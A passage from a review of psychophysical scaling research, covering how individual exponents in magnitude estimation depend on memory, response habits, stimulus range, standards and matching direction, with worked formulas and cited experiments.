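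Men who had a high exponent when they rated circles with numbers tended to have a high one when they rated dots with numbers too. But their exponent for circles didn't predict how steeply their squeezes would rise for the same circles. The correlation of 0.33 for dots is probably real, since it was 0.28 in another 48 men. Rule and Markley suggested that random dot patterns are complicated enough for people to see them differently.

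These correlations are hard to interpret directly, because each exponent has a stimulus part and a response part. Rule and Markley used some algebra to pull the parts apart. Let C and N be a man's exponents for the felt size of circles and the felt number of dots, and let M and H be his exponents for the felt size of numbers and the felt force of a squeeze. If the number R feels as large to him as a circle of area S, then, leaving out constants,

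R^M = S^C, so R = S^(C/M)

His four fitted exponents are therefore C/M and N/M for the number tasks, and C/H and N/H for the handgrip tasks.

M is the reciprocal of the m in the two-stage model, since a value V gives R = V^m there and V = R^M here. If numbers seem to someone to grow slowly, their M is small and their m is large, so they need a wide range of numbers to express a given range of sensation.

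Taking logarithms turns the divisions into subtractions, so the circles drop out when one subtracts the handgrip exponent from the number exponent:

log(C/M) − log(C/H) = log H − log M

The same subtraction for dots leaves the same quantity:

log(N/M) − log(N/H) = log H − log M

This gave Rule and Markley two estimates of log H − log M for each man, from separate sets of answers. The two estimates correlated 0.53. Subtracting the circle exponent from the dot exponent removes the response instead:

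log(N/M) − log(C/M) = log N − log C

log(N/H) − log(C/H) = log N − log C

These two estimates, one from numbers and one from squeezes, correlated −0.14. The response part of the exponents was fairly consistent across the two sets of stimuli, but the stimulus part was not at all consistent across the two responses.

The second subtraction would miss one kind of sensory difference. Suppose every increase, in circles and dots alike, seems steeper to some men than to others. These men would have a large C and a large N, and the subtraction would cancel what the two have in common. But they should then also have steep exponents in pairs of tasks that share neither stimulus nor response. Exponents in those pairs correlated only −0.03 and 0.20, so a general difference in how steep increases seem is unlikely to explain much. The handgrip result is also ambiguous because the same force may feel different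 to different men, which would be a difference in sensation. That explanation does not apply to numbers.

Ekman, Hosman and colleagues had interpreted a similar pattern in the opposite way in 1968. They had people estimate ratios for six kinds of stimuli and compared the ranges of their answers. The correlations between different kinds of stimuli were much lower than the reliability of the judgments. If people differed only in how they habitually use numbers, the correlations should have been about as high as the reliability. Ekman and colleagues attributed most of the reliable difference between people to sensitivity, though they also thought people's handling of numbers might be an important source of bias.

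Rule and Markley's data show the same gap. They compared answers to the first two presentations of each stimulus with answers to the last two, and the number exponents had a reliability of 0.90 for circles and 0.80 for dots. Yet the exponents for circles and dots correlated only 0.46, or about 0.54 after correction for unreliability. So a good part of what was consistent in a man's numbers for circles didn't carry over to dots. If this part reflected his sensitivity to circles, it should also have shown up in his squeezes for circles, but it didn't. It seems to have been specific to the numbers he gave those circles in that session. Memory could produce this, since a man who called a large circle 30 the first time might remember that and call it 30 again.

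### Asking again after an hour, a day or a week

Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian (1983), in *Consistency of individual exponents in cross-modal matching*, tested the role of memory. In a smaller 1971 study, they had asked people to give numbers for the areas of circles on two occasions. The exponents from the two occasions correlated at about 0.8 with no delay, about 0.4 with delays of up to eight weeks, and zero after eleven weeks. But each group had only 9 to 12 people, too few for a correlation of 0.4 to be significant.

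In the new experiments, students at a women's college looked through a booklet of nine lines, from 0.5 to 29.7 centimetres long, and wrote a number for each. Later, they unexpectedly received a second booklet with the same lines in a different order.

| Delay | Number of people | Correlation between exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 minutes | 79 | 0.36 |
| 40 minutes to 1 hour | 52 | 0.55 |
| 1 day | 70 | 0.35 |
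| 1 week | 83 | 0.09 |

The first three correlations could easily differ from one another by chance, but together they are clearly higher than the one-week correlation. Poor measurement doesn't explain the drop either, because the standard error of a single exponent was only about a third of the spread between people. The women differed from one another in both sessions, but the ones with steep exponents were not the same a week later. If the exponents reflected lasting differences in how long lines look to each woman, or lasting habits with numbers, the same women should have had steep exponents both times.

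The results for loudness were different. Women gave numbers to the loudness of a tone at seven levels, with 30 women for each delay, and the exponents from the two sessions correlated about 0.65 whether the second session followed at once or a week later. The same women also drew lines to match the brightness of a disk of light. Those exponents correlated about 0.6 after 35 minutes or a day, but not significantly after a week or with no delay. The lack of a significant correlation with no delay is hard to explain by memory.

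Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian suspected that people remember numbers for tones better than numbers for lengths. Most people have often put numbers to lengths, and these old pairings may interfere with memory for new ones. Hardly anyone has put numbers to tones, so there is less to confuse with last week's answers. Another possible explanation for the results is that people differ lastingly in how they judge loudness but not length.

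To test this, the experimenter had each woman judge the loudness of tones in two series with no delay between them. The experimenter assigned a number, called the modulus, to the first tone in each series, and chose the second modulus so that the woman would need different numbers from before. Suppose she has called three tones 5, 10 and 20, and the experimenter now calls the softest one 40. She can still answer 80 and 160 for the other two, which preserves the ratios and therefore the exponent. If the exponent reflects her hearing or a lasting way of using ratios, the new modulus shouldn't change it. But if she had arrived at 5, 10 and 20 more or less by accident and would otherwise have repeated them, she has to choose again, and the exponent may change.

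The correlation fell to 0.02 in a first experiment with 32 women and 0.27 in a second with 35. Combined, the two experiments gave a correlation of 0.11, far below the 0.65 that the ordinary procedure gave even after a week. This suggests that much of the earlier consistency came from participants repeating the same or similar numbers.

It also gives Rule and Markley's correlations another possible explanation. The men did all four tasks in one session, and the experimenters called both the middle circle and the middle dot pattern 10. A man who had gone up to 40 for circles might go up to about 40 for dots, and a man who had squeezed gently for circles might keep squeezing gently. The exponents would then correlate wherever the response stayed the same, and so would the two estimates of log H − log M. The algebra separates response from stimulus, but it doesn't separate a lasting habit from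 a range of numbers a man settled on earlier in the session.

The men didn't simply reuse one set of numbers, though. Judging by the average exponents, they gave the largest circle a number about 8 times as high as the smallest, but gave the pattern with the most dots a number only about 4.6 times as high as the one with the fewest. Partial copying could still produce a correlation of 0.46. The same problem arises whenever someone checks a rater's consistency by showing an item again soon afterwards, including when the item is an AI answer.

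Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian also tested for a habit that might affect every kind of response. If some people spread all their responses widely, the women who had large exponents when they rated loudness with numbers should also have had large exponents when they drew lines to represent brightness. The correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. This is evidence against a general tendency to exaggerate or hold back, but a woman could still have a lasting habit with numbers and a different one with lines.

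### Fixed steps and old answers times ten

Five of the women in the modulus experiments seemed to keep the same difference between the numbers they gave to neighbouring tones, whatever the modulus was. One of them had a first modulus of 8.5 and apparently moved up or down by 1 for each step in loudness. She then used much the same steps around a far larger modulus.

Suppose someone with this strategy gives nine tones the numbers 4 to 12 in the first series and 46 to 54 in the second. The loudest tone's number is three times the softest's in the first series but only about 1.17 times in the second, so the second fitted exponent is about one-seventh as large. Several women in the second experiment did have a normal exponent in one series and an exponent between 0.05 and 0.10 in the other.

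Perhaps six other women multiplied their old answers by 10 or 100. In the clearest case, six of the nine tones got exactly ten times their earlier number. The exponent stayed the same, but because the women remembered their earlier numbers. Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian concluded that people like to reuse their old numbers and sometimes do so despite an experimenter's attempts to stop them. When the researchers left out both groups, the correlation was still only 0.11.

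The women who used fixed steps also show that exponents can be a poor measure of response habits. Someone who always moves in steps of 1 uses numbers very consistently, yet her exponent changes with every new modulus. An exponent describes a person's response function well only if that function is close to a power function. Other women may have mixed ratios and fixed steps, in which case the low retest correlation would understate how consistently they used numbers.

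### How much of the difference lasts

A retest correlation can fall because people's two scores have less in common, or because something has added unrelated variation to each score. Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian checked for the second possibility. Compared with the loudness experiment in which women chose their own numbers, the assigned moduli raised the variance of the exponents from 0.028 to 0.058 in the first series and from 0.023 to 0.082 in the second. But the covariance, which measures what the two series have in common, fell from 0.018 to 0.008. They then calculated what the correlation would have been with the new covariance and the old variances:

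0.008 / √(0.028 × 0.023) ≈ 0.32

They took this to mean that lasting individual differences account for less than 10 percent of the variance, which is the square of 0.32.

That figure is probably too low, because the squared correlation is the share of the variance in one series that the other predicts, not the share that lasts. If each exponent is the sum of a lasting part and a part specific to the series, and the specific parts are unrelated, then the covariance between the two series equals the variance of the lasting part, and the share that lasts is the unsquared correlation. This gives 32 percent with the old variances, or 11 percent with the variances that the women produced. Either way, the covariance fell by more than half, so a large part of the apparent stability of loudness exponents depended on reusing numbers, though the part that remained may not be negligible.

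Other laboratories found more stability. In *Individual differences in power functions for a 1-week intersession interval* (Engeland and Dawson, 1974), people gave numbers for the areas of circles twice. Their exponents had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.73 with no delay and 0.58 after a week. Kendall's correlation is usually lower than the ordinary correlation. If the exponents are normally distributed, 0.58 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.79.

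Other people in the same experiment judged circles in one session and tones in the other, so remembering that a particular circle had been 20 wouldn't have helped them. Their exponents had a rank correlation of 0.45 with no delay and 0.39 after a week, or roughly 0.65 and 0.57 as ordinary correlations. A lasting habit with numbers would explain this better than memory for particular answers. Engeland and Dawson allowed for another possibility, that people tend to repeat a range of responses and carry it over to new stimuli.

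In a second experiment, people matched the sizes of 13 circles by keeping a lamp lit for longer or shorter times. Engeland and Dawson expected durations to be harder to remember than numbers, which have more landmarks, and they presented each circle only once per session. The rank correlation was 0.33 with no delay and 0.62 after a week. The difference was not significant, and it is hard to see why exponents should become more stable with time. Each of these correlations comes from only 16 people, so the exact figures are imprecise, but all were significantly above zero.

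*Individual differences in magnitude estimation of loudness* (Logue, 1976) found a correlation of 0.59 between sessions eleven weeks apart. The 22 participants heard 13 levels of a tone twice in each session. Half of them heard the tones in a different order the second time, and their correlation of 0.58 was not significantly lower than the 0.69 for those who heard the same order. Logue pointed out that a learned habit with numbers and a permanent physiological difference would lead to the same behaviour, so the result doesn't show which one is responsible.

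Even after eleven weeks, a person might remember roughly how low and how high their numbers for the tones had gone, and they wouldn't need to remember every number. Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian considered Logue's finding compatible with their own, because the loudness correlations in their experiments had also stayed high over time until they changed the modulus. They also cited a study by King and Lockhead in which people learned, with feedback, to give assigned numbers to as many as 30 tones only one decibel apart. That study shows that people can remember a great deal about such pairings when they get feedback, but not that they do so without it.

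*Stability of line-length estimates using the method of absolute magnitude estimation* (Verrillo, 1983) has the longest delays. Nine people gave numbers for the lengths of projected lines twice, a year apart, and another nine did so two years apart. The exponents from the two sessions correlated 0.80 after one year and 0.92 after two. The numbers themselves also changed little. For example, one person's answers had a geometric mean of 1.65 in the first session and 1.64 two years later. Only one of the 18 people reported remembering their earlier answers.

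This conflicts with the correlation of 0.09 that Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian found for line length after a week. In a group of nine, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96. But the lower limit for the two-year group is about 0.6, and with 83 women in the one-week group, a true correlation much above 0.3 is unlikely. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the conflict well.

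Differences in procedure may explain the different results. Verrillo asked people to choose numbers that felt as large as the line looked long, in keeping with Zwislocki and Goodman's view that people pair numbers with sensations in an absolute way. Verrillo also controlled the lighting and viewing distance, whereas the students in Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian's study worked through booklets in class. Eight of Verrillo's participants had done magnitude estimation before. If such details determine whether a person's exponent lasts two years or a week, the exponent isn't a fixed characteristic that any version of the task will measure. None of these experiments combined a long delay with both a new modulus and a new response, which would have been the most informative test.

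### Matching opinions

Opinions have no physical scale, but a researcher can ask people to express the same opinion with two responses and compare them. Dawson and Mirando (1975), in *Sensory-modality opinion scales for individual subjects*, showed 16 students twelve strings of three letters, ranging from BAD and CUB to RZQ and YQG. The students expressed how hard each string was to pronounce by squeezing a handle and, in a separate task, by keeping a lamp lit for a shorter or longer time. They repeated both tasks about two weeks later.

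Suppose a string has a felt difficulty V, and the student squeezes with force F = V^a and lights the lamp for a time T = V^b. Substituting one equation into the other gives

F = T^(a/b)

V has dropped out, so the exponent a/b depends on how the student uses the two responses and not on what the student thinks of the strings. For the pooled data it was 0.71, close to the 0.65 predicted from earlier experiments on force and duration. For individuals it ranged from 0.31 to 1.56. When a harder string led a student to double the time, the squeeze became only about 1.2 times as strong for the student with the lowest exponent, but nearly three times as strong for the student with the highest.

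These individual exponents correlated 0.64 between the two sessions. Since the opinion cancels out, this is good evidence that differences in how people respond last at least two weeks, even when there are no numbers to remember. The differences could still come from habits or from how force and duration feel to each student. A student might also remember roughly how hard and how long the earlier responses were.

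The students agreed closely about which strings were harder, and each student's own matches were consistent across the two responses and the two sessions. But since nearly everyone finds YQG harder than BAD, this consistency doesn't show that *personal* opinions carried over from one response to the other. To find out, Dawson and Mirando would have had to check whether each student's disagreements with the group were the same in both responses.

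Bruinsma and Saris (1984), in *Effects of Response Functions in Survey Interviews on Evaluations of Job Qualifications*, looked for individual response functions in a survey of 505 workers at a Dutch steel factory. The workers judged how qualified someone would be with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 15 or 20 years of experience, compared with someone who had four. They did the same for levels of education and numbers of subordinates. When Bruinsma and Saris plotted the group's average judgments against an individual worker's judgments, the points usually lay close to a straight line, but the line differed between workers because some spread their answers over a wider range than others.

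The researchers then used each worker's line to convert that worker's answers to the group's scale, as one converts Fahrenheit to Celsius. This reduced the unexplained variance in the general judgments from 38.8 to 14.9 percent for experience, from 50.2 to 21.9 percent for education, and from 59.9 to 46.1 percent for leadership.

The conversion may remove real differences of opinion along with response habits. A worker who believes experience matters a great deal will spread their answers widely, and so will a worker who just likes extreme numbers. The conversion pulls both towards the group average. Bruinsma and Saris justified it by the strong consensus among the workers, but the straight lines show agreement only about the relative spacing of the levels. Two workers can agree that the step from one year of experience to ten is twice the step from ten to twenty and still disagree about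 how much either step matters.

The workers' ratings of their own qualifications offer a partial check. If the lines reflected only how each worker used the scale, converting these ratings should also have reduced the unexplained variance. It did so slightly for experience, from 28.0 to 25.1 percent, but the variance increased from 67.3 to 71.3 percent for education and from 67.3 to 80.2 percent for leadership. Bruinsma and Saris thought other influences on people's judgments of themselves were responsible. That is plausible, but the large improvements in the general judgments could then still be interpreted either way.

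Differences in ratings are easier to interpret when people rate things whose true sizes are known. Sociometric Research Foundation's *Variation in Response Functions* reports that in experiments Saris published in 1988, people used scales differently even when they judged the sizes of rectangles. People are unlikely to have had very different opinions about the rectangles. Survey researchers have since tracked such habits in the same people over longer periods.

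### When a response habit begins in the senses

Results from Rule and Markley and from Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian suggest that sensory differences contribute little to the differences between exponents, but some other results suggest a larger role. In a 1971 paper for the British Acoustical Society, J. T. Reason compared people's loudness exponents with measures that didn't involve numerical ratings. People with steeper exponents tended to report more motion sickness, with rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.30 in two groups. The exponents were also fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.63 over three months.

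In a further experiment with 32 people, Reason measured how reaction times changed as a tone became louder. People whose reaction times depended more on loudness also had larger loudness exponents, but people who were fast in general did not. A habit in how people use numbers can't explain this, because reacting to a tone requires no numbers. Reason concluded that people's nervous systems differ in how they code intensity. However, the correlations with motion sickness are weak, so most of the variation in exponents could have other causes.

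Daning (1992), in *Intraindividual consistencies in psychophysical judgment and the psychophysical function*, tried to rule out number habits and memory. Six people matched weights, finger spans and tones without using numbers. Their sessions were widely spaced, and they used each kind of response only once per session. Their judgments were consistent, and Daning concluded that the differences between them had a perceptual basis, but acknowledged that the matches couldn't show whether a response function was masking the underlying function.

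Experiments with only two possible answers can more directly separate what people perceive from how they respond. Some people tend to report that a level picture tilts one way. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* describes an experiment that changed which response stood for which stimulus. Someone who favours one response should keep favouring it when its meaning changes, while someone who sees the picture as tilted should switch. About half of the participants had biases consistent with a purely sensory origin, about half had a mixture of sensory and decisional bias, and very few had a purely decisional bias. Across participants, the sensory part was about three times as large as the decisional part.

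Even a preference for one answer can have a sensory cause. *Response Bias Reflects Individual Differences in Sensory Encoding* (Rahnev, 2021) proposes that people may favour one category because the internal signals from the other are more variable. Suppose that signals from category A centre on −1 and signals from category B on +1. If both vary equally, the best rule is to answer B whenever the signal is above 0. But if the standard deviation is 2 for A and 1 for B, a signal of 0 is more likely to come from B, because A's signals are spread over a wider range. The best rule is then to answer B for some signals below 0 as well. Someone following this rule will answer B about 61 percent of the time, even if A and B are equally common.

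This follows from sensible use of uneven signals, although an observer who saw only the answers might take it for a habit of saying B. Rahnev tested the idea in three tasks, each with 443 to 498 people, and traced differences in their response biases to differences in sensory encoding.

These people chose between two answers and didn't rate how strong anything was, so the results don't show how much of the variation in exponents is sensory. But something similar could affect graded ratings. A person whose impressions of very loud sounds are unreliable might sensibly avoid extreme numbers for them, and would do so again a year later even without remembering any earlier answers.

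## Experiments that change the range, the reference or the numbers

Laboratories that measure loudness in much the same way get very different exponents. According to Mertens and colleagues, the psychologist Lawrence Marks reported values from 0.24 to 0.85. Making a sound ten times as strong multiplies its rating by about 1.7 with the lowest exponent and by about 7 with the highest. Average hearing is unlikely to differ that much between laboratories, so much of the spread probably comes from the stimuli, the reference and the way people have to answer. Some researchers try to reduce the spread by first training everyone on a common scale. To find its causes, researchers have to keep the stimuli the same and change the setting.

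### The range of stimuli

Poulton's 1967 paper *Population norms of top sensory magnitudes and S. S. Stevens' exponents* compared 21 of Stevens's exponents with the ranges of stimuli used to obtain them. For brightness, the strongest light was a million times as intense as the weakest, and the exponent was 0.33. For electric shock, the strongest current was only three times the weakest, and the exponent was 3.5. These figures imply that the highest number people gave was roughly 95 times the lowest for light and 50 times the lowest for shock, as if they had spread a similar range of numbers over whatever stimuli they were given. Across all 21 cases, the rank correlation between exponent and stimulus range was −0.60. Poulton squared this and concluded that range accounted for 36 percent of the variance, although the square of this kind of rank correlation isn't really a share of variance.

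The correlation has another possible explanation. Experimenters choose stimuli that the senses can handle, and a fingertip can't tolerate a millionfold range of electric current. Robert Teghtsoonian argued that senses with a narrow working range have large exponents because the whole span of sensation has to fit into that range. If he is right, the correlation reflects a real difference between the senses.

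Researchers have to vary the range within one sense to separate these explanations. *Bias effects on magnitude and ratio estimation power function exponents* (Fagot and Pokorny, 1989) reports that Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian did this for loudness and distance in 1978. They found that range systematically affected the exponent even when they gave people no standard. Wider ranges usually give smaller exponents, but not always. In *A power law for perceived contrast in human vision*, Gottesman, Rubin and Legge (1981) found that exponents for visual contrast stayed near 0.7 when the range grew from tenfold to a hundredfold.

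An exponent can also change without any change in the ratings. Bernasconi and Seri (2016) explain in *What are we estimating when we fit Stevens' power law?* that if a person's curve on logarithmic axes is slightly bent, a straight line fitted to one part of it will have a different slope from a line fitted to the whole. The best way to rule this out is to include the same stimuli in a narrow and a wide set and fit the exponent only to those shared stimuli.

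*Intensity resolution and subjective magnitude in psychophysical scaling* (Ward, Armstrong and Golestani, 1996) reports an experiment in which 18 students judged the loudness of two sets of tones. Both sets included the same six tones from 61 to 76 decibels. Each set also had four tones of its own, which extended the narrow set to 55–82 decibels and the wide set to 40–97. Each student made about 600 judgments a day, with one set on the first day and the other on the next. Six students rated loudness from 1 to 10, six chose their own numbers under instructions like Zwislocki and Goodman's, and six adjusted the brightness of a light.

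| Response | Average exponent for the six shared tones, narrow set | Wide set |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Freely chosen numbers | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Brightness of a light | 1.07 | 0.76 |

All 18 students had a lower exponent in the wide set. For students who chose their own numbers, the average exponents imply that, of the tones in both sets, the loudest got about 2.3 times the number of the softest in the narrow set and about 1.7 times in the wide one. This counts against the claim that the right instructions make judgments absolute. Habits in using numbers can't explain the drop, because the exponent also fell for students who adjusted a light.

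But the students didn't judge the tones only by their place in the set. The narrow set covered 27 decibels and the wide one 57. If students had spread the same range of responses over each, the wide-set exponents would have been about 0.47 times the narrow-set ones, but they were 0.63 to 0.71 times as large. Students using the 1-to-10 scale also gave more extreme ratings to the ends of the wide set than to the ends of the narrow one, even though the instructions tied the ends of both sets to 1 and 10. Memory may account for some of this, because on the second day students could reuse responses from the first.

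Responses to neighbouring tones also overlapped more in the wide set, so the students distinguished the tones less well. Ward and colleagues thought people might be sorting tones into rough categories before answering. They also considered Schneider and Parker's theory that hearing works like an amplifier, with the gain set low enough to keep the loudest tone in the set from distorting. Lower gain would bring all the sensations closer together, so their spacing should depend on the loudest tone in the set but not on the softest.

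Parker and Schneider had people compare loudness intervals in three sets: 15 tones from 23 to 95 decibels, the ten softest of these, and the ten loudest. They derived loudness scales from these comparisons, without using ratings. The full set and the ten loudest tones, which shared the same loudest tone, produced the same scale, but the ten softest produced a different one. The amplifier theory predicts this pattern, which suggests that part of the range effect arises before people choose a response. A rating could then accurately report a sensation that would have been different in another set.

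### Range and rank in one formula

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory describes how ratings on a fixed scale depend on the other items in the set. It assumes that people consider both how far an item lies between the lowest and highest values and how many items rank below it:

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R = (V − V_min) / (V_max − V_min)

F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

V is the item's underlying value, N is the number of items, and the lowest item has rank 1. The weight w is how much the range counts compared with the rank. J runs from 0 to 1, so on a 7-point scale the rating is 1 + 6J.

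Suppose a person values an item at 40, and the other five items in the set at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 100. The item lies 0.4 of the way up the range, so R is 0.4. It ranks fifth from the bottom of six, so F is 4/5, or 0.8. With w at 0.5, J is 0.6 and the rating is 4.6. If the same item appears in a set with others valued at 0, 60, 70, 90 and 100, R is still 0.4, but the item ranks second from the bottom, so F is 0.2. J falls to 0.3 and the rating to 2.8, even though the person still values the item at 40.

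If the theory is right and we know w, we can undo the effect by subtracting the rank part and dividing by w. This gives (0.6 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.4 in the first set and (0.3 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.4 in the second. Ratings can therefore depend heavily on context even when the underlying scale is fixed. In practice, researchers must estimate both w and the values from the ratings, which requires the same items to appear in several sets.

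In Ward and colleagues' experiment, the six shared tones ranked third to eighth in both sets, so under this theory only the range part could have brought their ratings closer together.

### The standard and the previous trial

Exponents tend to be larger when the standard is near the middle of the range than near either end. Bernasconi and Seri cite a 1955 experiment in which Engen and Levy found this with 60 people, for both weight and brightness.

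Fagot and Pokorny tried to remove the effect with a model of bias. They asked 12 people to judge nine weights and nine tones against three standards, each called 100. The model multiplies every judgment by a constant that depends on the standard and on whether the weight or tone being judged is above or below it.

Suppose perceived heaviness grows in proportion to weight, and someone rates weights of 200 and 400 grams against a 100-gram standard that is assigned the number 100. Without bias, they would say 200 and 400. If bias multiplies their ratings of weights heavier than the standard by 0.8, they say 160 and 320. Comparing the 200-gram weight with the standard then gives an exponent of log 1.6 / log 2, or about 0.68, which is too low. Comparing the two heavier weights with each other gives the correct exponent of 1, because 320 is still twice 160.

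Accounting for bias nearly eliminated the effect of the standard in Fagot and Pokorny's data. This is good evidence that context effects can be regular enough to correct. But the corrected exponent is still the product p × m.

Leaving out the standard doesn't solve the problem. When the same 12 people judged single stimuli without a standard, their exponents depended on which part of the range Fagot and Pokorny used to calculate them. This effect was much stronger than any effect of the standards that remained after the correction.

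Without a standard, people may compare each stimulus with the one before. If they called one tone 20 and the next seems 1.5 times as loud, they call it 30, and if 20 was too high, 30 is too. Lockhead and his students found that when people identify tones, a tone can influence responses as many as five trials later. Others found similar effects in magnitude estimation. Presenting the stimuli in random order spreads these effects over all of them, so averaging reduces the effects, but this doesn't show whether people use a fixed scale or only compare each stimulus with earlier ones. DeCarlo and Cross (1990), in *Sequential Effects in Magnitude Scaling*, proposed a theory of relative judgment and a regression model to reconcile apparently contradictory findings about these effects.

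The previous trial could influence a rating by changing what people sense or how they judge it. Fitze (2026), in *Cross-Modal Transfer as a Window*, argues for testing whether this influence carries over from one sense to another. If a loud tone changed how people judged the next light, adaptation in the ear couldn't be the reason.

### Matching in both directions

When people match two kinds of stimuli, the result depends on which one they adjust. In *Regression effect in psychophysical judgment* (1966), Stevens and Greenbaum had ten people adjust the duration of a red light to match that of a noise. They set the light to 0.34 seconds for a 0.3-second noise, but to only 4.09 seconds for a 5-second noise. Both settings were closer to the middle of the range than the noises were. When people adjusted the noise to match the light, they narrowed the range of the noise. Stevens and Greenbaum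 called this narrowing the *regression effect*.

Suppose the undistorted match between A and B is A = B^b, and that people narrow whichever stimulus they control by a factor c below 1 on the logarithmic scale. When they adjust A, the result is

A = B^(b × c)

When they adjust B, the result is B = A^(c/b), which is the same as

A = B^(b/c)

The same sensations therefore lead to two exponents, one too low and one too high. The exponent was 0.87 when people gave numbers to the durations of noises, and 1.20 when they produced noises with durations to fit given numbers. If c was the same in both tasks, it was about 0.85, and the undistorted exponent was √(0.87 × 1.20), or about 1.02.

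Stevens and Greenbaum favoured this kind of average but doubted that the errors would always cancel exactly. One person in an earlier study had a loudness exponent of 0.4 when giving numbers and 0.9 when adjusting the sound. This kind of average gives 0.6, the standard figure for loudness, but they warned that it might not be the right one for that person. If people keep their responses within a narrow range, their sensations will seem to grow unusually slowly with the stimulus when they give numbers and unusually quickly when they adjust the stimulus. In surveys and ratings of preferences, people only give numbers, so researchers can't detect this by comparing the two tasks.

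The effect also occurs with changing sounds. In Schlittenlacher and Ellermeier (2021), *Continuous Magnitude Production of Loudness*, 20 people continuously adjusted the length of a line to match the loudness of music. The experimenters then lengthened or shortened parts of each person's line recordings and played them back, and the person adjusted the volume to match. Under the power law, people should have raised the volume by 10 decibels when a line doubled in length, but on average they raised it by 4.4. Some of this shortfall may have come from inattention or slow reactions, since in 13 percent of these cases people still hadn't changed the volume after five seconds.

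Stevens and Greenbaum suggested several causes for the regression effect, including equipment with a limited range, discomfort with loud sounds, personal caution and random error. The influence of earlier trials can't fully explain the effect, because it also appeared in an experiment in which each person made only one match.

Heller (2021), in *Internal References in Cross-Modal Judgments*, links the regression effect to the internal references described earlier, which may shift when a stimulus changes from fixed to adjustable. *Cross-modal matching and internal references* reports a replication of a classic light and sound experiment, where individuals also showed the effect. If Heller is right, the effect should disappear when people don't know which stimulus is the standard.

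Naumann and Oelert, in *Beyond the Regression Effect*, tested this by asking six people to choose the more intense of a light and a sound. A computer adjusted the pairs until it found the point where the two seemed equal. The results were mixed. If the effect had clearly disappeared, that would have supported Heller's prediction, but it wouldn't have shown that internal references were the cause. Caution in adjusting a control would predict the same result, because people who choose between two stimuli have no control to adjust.

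### When brighter means a smaller number

Mertens and colleagues kept the stimuli and the reference the same but changed what the numbers meant. They suspected that people who think in differences might use all the numbers from 10, the reference's value, down to 1 for dark rectangles, but go no higher than, say, 30 for bright ones. The darkest rectangle would then count as ten times darker than the reference, and the brightest as only three times brighter.

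In the first study, 20 people rated brightness with the standard method and also on a reversed scale, where numbers below 10 meant brighter. In the other two studies, separate groups used the standard method or a one-directional method. With the one-directional method, people first said whether a stimulus was brighter or darker than the reference, then gave a number above 10 in either case, so "twice as bright" and "twice as dark" were both 20. The third study used the saturation of red instead of brightness.

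| Study | Participants | Alternative to the standard method | Exponent, standard and alternative | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, brightness | 20, who used both methods | Reversed scale | Not estimated | 0.17 |
| 2, brightness | 16 and 18 | One-directional | 0.44 and 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 3, red saturation | 18 and 18 | One-directional | 1.99 and 1.73 | 0.22 |

The effect size, generalised eta squared, measures the share of variation in the logarithms of the ratings that is associated with a factor. Here it measures how much the effect of the stimulus depended on the method. All three effects were statistically significant.

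On the reversed scale, people gave more extreme ratings to the brightest rectangles and less extreme ones to the darkest, as the hypothesis predicts. The one-directional method also made ratings of weak stimuli less extreme. The extra question about brighter or darker didn't cause this, because another 19 people answered it before using the standard scale, and their ratings had an exponent of 0.42.

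The changes in the exponents are less certain, because the 95 percent intervals for the two methods overlapped in both the second and third studies. In the second, they were 0.35 to 0.53 for the standard method and 0.41 to 0.70 for the alternative. Mertens and colleagues also found that a straight line fitted the one-directional brightness ratings better than a power function did, and suggested that perceived brightness may be linear. But only the power function had to pass through zero, and its fitted exponent of 0.55 is far from the 1 that would make it a straight line. Participants using the alternative method also still had to judge ratios, such as "twice as dark".

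Answers of zero complicate the third study. Mertens and colleagues replaced each zero with 0.001 so they could take logarithms, which counts as 10,000 times weaker than the reference. Zeros made up 5.7 percent of all trials, and only the standard method allowed answers below 10. Even a few zeros can lower the average a lot. For example, if one answer in five is zero and the rest are 1, the average on the logarithmic scale corresponds to a rating of 0.25. The average rating of the palest red was 0.137 with the standard method and 3.808 with the alternative, but part of this gap probably comes from the replaced zeros. Under 1 percent of ratings were zero in the other two studies, so their results are more convincing.

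Michael Birnbaum had long argued that people told to judge ratios judge differences instead. The studies support this for at least some people. The stimuli were the same under both methods, so the distortion most likely arose when people turned their impressions into numbers.

### Is there a fixed scale to recover?

Gregory Lockhead and Donald Laming take the more radical view that people judge stimuli only relative to other stimuli, so their ratings don't reflect a fixed scale. Laming argued that the power law depends on how experimenters lead people to assign numbers and isn't a property of perception. Defenders of scaling reply that context affects what people report, and that researchers can control or correct for it. Zwislocki and Goodman tried to control it through instructions. Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian proposed a model that would separate the power law's exponent from the effect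 of range.

Most context effects don't distinguish between these views, since Parducci's formula produces large effects from fixed values. Ward and colleagues' results are more informative because the exponents fell by less than purely relative judgment would predict. In an experiment by Metzger (2022), people felt materials and called each one hard or soft. One group felt all 18 materials, another only the 13 softest, and a third only the 13 hardest. If people judged only relative to the set, the boundary between hard and soft should have settled near the middle of each set. In all three groups it was away from the middle and tended to move further away over time. People seem to have brought some standard of softness with them, though Metzger allows that the range may also have played a role.

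The defenders' position has problems too. Absolute instructions didn't prevent the range effect, and Parker and Schneider's results suggest that context can change the sensation as well as the report. If so, correcting the report would recover how loud a tone seemed in that set of tones, but the same tone might seem louder or softer in another set.

An intermediate position fits these results best. Heller proposes one that combines fixed correspondences between the senses with relative judgments. A strong test would be to estimate people's underlying values from their ratings of some sets of items, then use those values to predict ratings of the same items in new sets. If the same values predicted ratings across sets, there would be a fixed scale in a useful sense, even if its exact shape remained unknown. If researchers needed new values for every set, the results would support Lockhead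 and Laming instead.

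## Training raters on a common scale

Researchers can also teach everyone to use numbers in the same way before they rate anything of interest. In *Constrained scaling* (2000), West, Ward and Khosla trained people to rate tones by a fixed formula, then had them rate other sounds and lights on the scale they had learned. The formula was

R = 16.6 × P^0.60

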